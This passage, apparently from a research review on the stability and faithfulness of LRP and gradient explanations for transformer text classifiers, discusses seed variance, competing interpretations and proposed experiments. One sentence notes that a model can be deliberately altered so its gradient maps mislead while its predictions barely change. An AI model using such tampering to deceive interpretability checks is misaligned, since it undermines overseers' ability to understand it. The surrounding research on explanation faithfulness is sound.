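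Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) tested the stability of LRP in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They trained CamemBERT, a French transformer, to tell opinion articles from news reports, using a corpus of 10,000 articles from the website of a Belgian public broadcaster. They changed only the random seed between training runs. They then compared models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, using texts that those models labelled the same way.

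The LRP maps still varied from seed to seed. Bogaert and colleagues conclude that a map from one model is not enough, and that researchers should report the distribution of scores across many training runs. The variation also makes explanations less concise, because different runs highlight different words.

A simpler model, a logistic regression on linguistic features, always converges to the same solution in training, so its explanations are the same every time. It was slightly less accurate than CamemBERT, but adding features drawn from CamemBERT's LRP maps narrowed the gap while keeping the explanations stable.

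This study used a 2021 LRP method for transformers that predates CP-LRP and AttnLRP. It covers only one model and one task, so it does not show whether gradient maps would have varied less.

Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone can deliberately alter a model so that its gradient maps become misleading while its predictions hardly change.

### Bad maps or fragile models

Researchers disagree about what an unstable map proves. Ivankay and colleagues take their results as evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, and Yin and colleagues use stability as a criterion for faithfulness. Both assume that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only if it reaches them in a similar way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg had described.

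Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption that faithful explanations must be similar whenever the inputs and outputs are similar. They imagine two photos of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. A model could recognise one by the shape of the body and the other by the shape of the ears, with equal confidence. The outputs would be the same, but a faithful explanation would have to change. They also cite evidence that some text classifiers rely on different parts of similar texts while predicting the same label. They therefore advise against using stability to measure faithfulness, but still value it because people find stable explanations easier to understand.

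Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the instability to the network rather than to the maps. A gradient map correctly measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in one particular input, both before and after an attack. If the two maps differ, the network's sensitivity has changed.

Feng and colleagues also attribute the problem to the model, and they support this with an experiment in which they trained their models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Afterwards, input reduction left an average of 5.0 words in the questions about paragraphs instead of 2.3, and people's score on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The model's own accuracy on full questions did not fall. The importance scores came from Gradient×Input both times, so the model must have caused at least part of the problem. The experiment did not measure whether the maps also became more stable.

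The defence by Ghorbani and colleagues is convincing if the scores are meant to measure sensitivity, but not if they are meant to measure contribution. When a hidden unit switched off in the small network, the Gradient×Input score of "great" halved while its leave-one-out score barely changed. Someone who read the Gradient×Input score as the word's contribution would wrongly conclude that "great" had lost half its importance.

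LRP is even harder to defend in this way. Where its scores differ from those of Gradient×Input, they depend on the chosen rules, so there is no separate quantity of which a changed map must be an accurate measurement.

### Experiments that could separate the two

Atanasova and colleagues take pairs of texts, measure how much the model's activations differ and how much the maps differ, and correlate the two sets of differences. They do the same for pairs of models trained from different seeds. If the maps change mostly when the activations change, the instability probably comes from the model. If the maps change while the activations stay almost the same, the method is the more likely cause.

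This design is weak because it averages activations over the whole network. A model can encode information it never uses for the task, so its activations may change for reasons unrelated to the decision. The average could also hide a small change in one decisive unit.

A more direct test would measure the effect of removing each unchanged word before and after a word swap. If these leave-one-out scores stay the same while the words' relevance scores change, the relevance map is a poor guide to the effect of removing them. If both change together, the model probably uses the words differently after the swap. The test is feasible for short reviews, but researchers would also need to remove groups of words, because leave-one-out can miss redundant evidence.

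Planted shortcuts like those of Bastings and colleagues would provide the clearest answer. Researchers could swap ordinary words around the special token, then replace the token itself to check that it still controls the prediction. If it does, the main reason for the decision has not changed, and a map that stops highlighting the token after the swap is wrong. They could run gradients, CP-LRP and AttnLRP on the same texts and count how often each method's map stops highlighting the token, which would also avoid the problem with rank correlation. The test would not settle what happens in ordinary reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words and a swap may actually change which of them the model uses.
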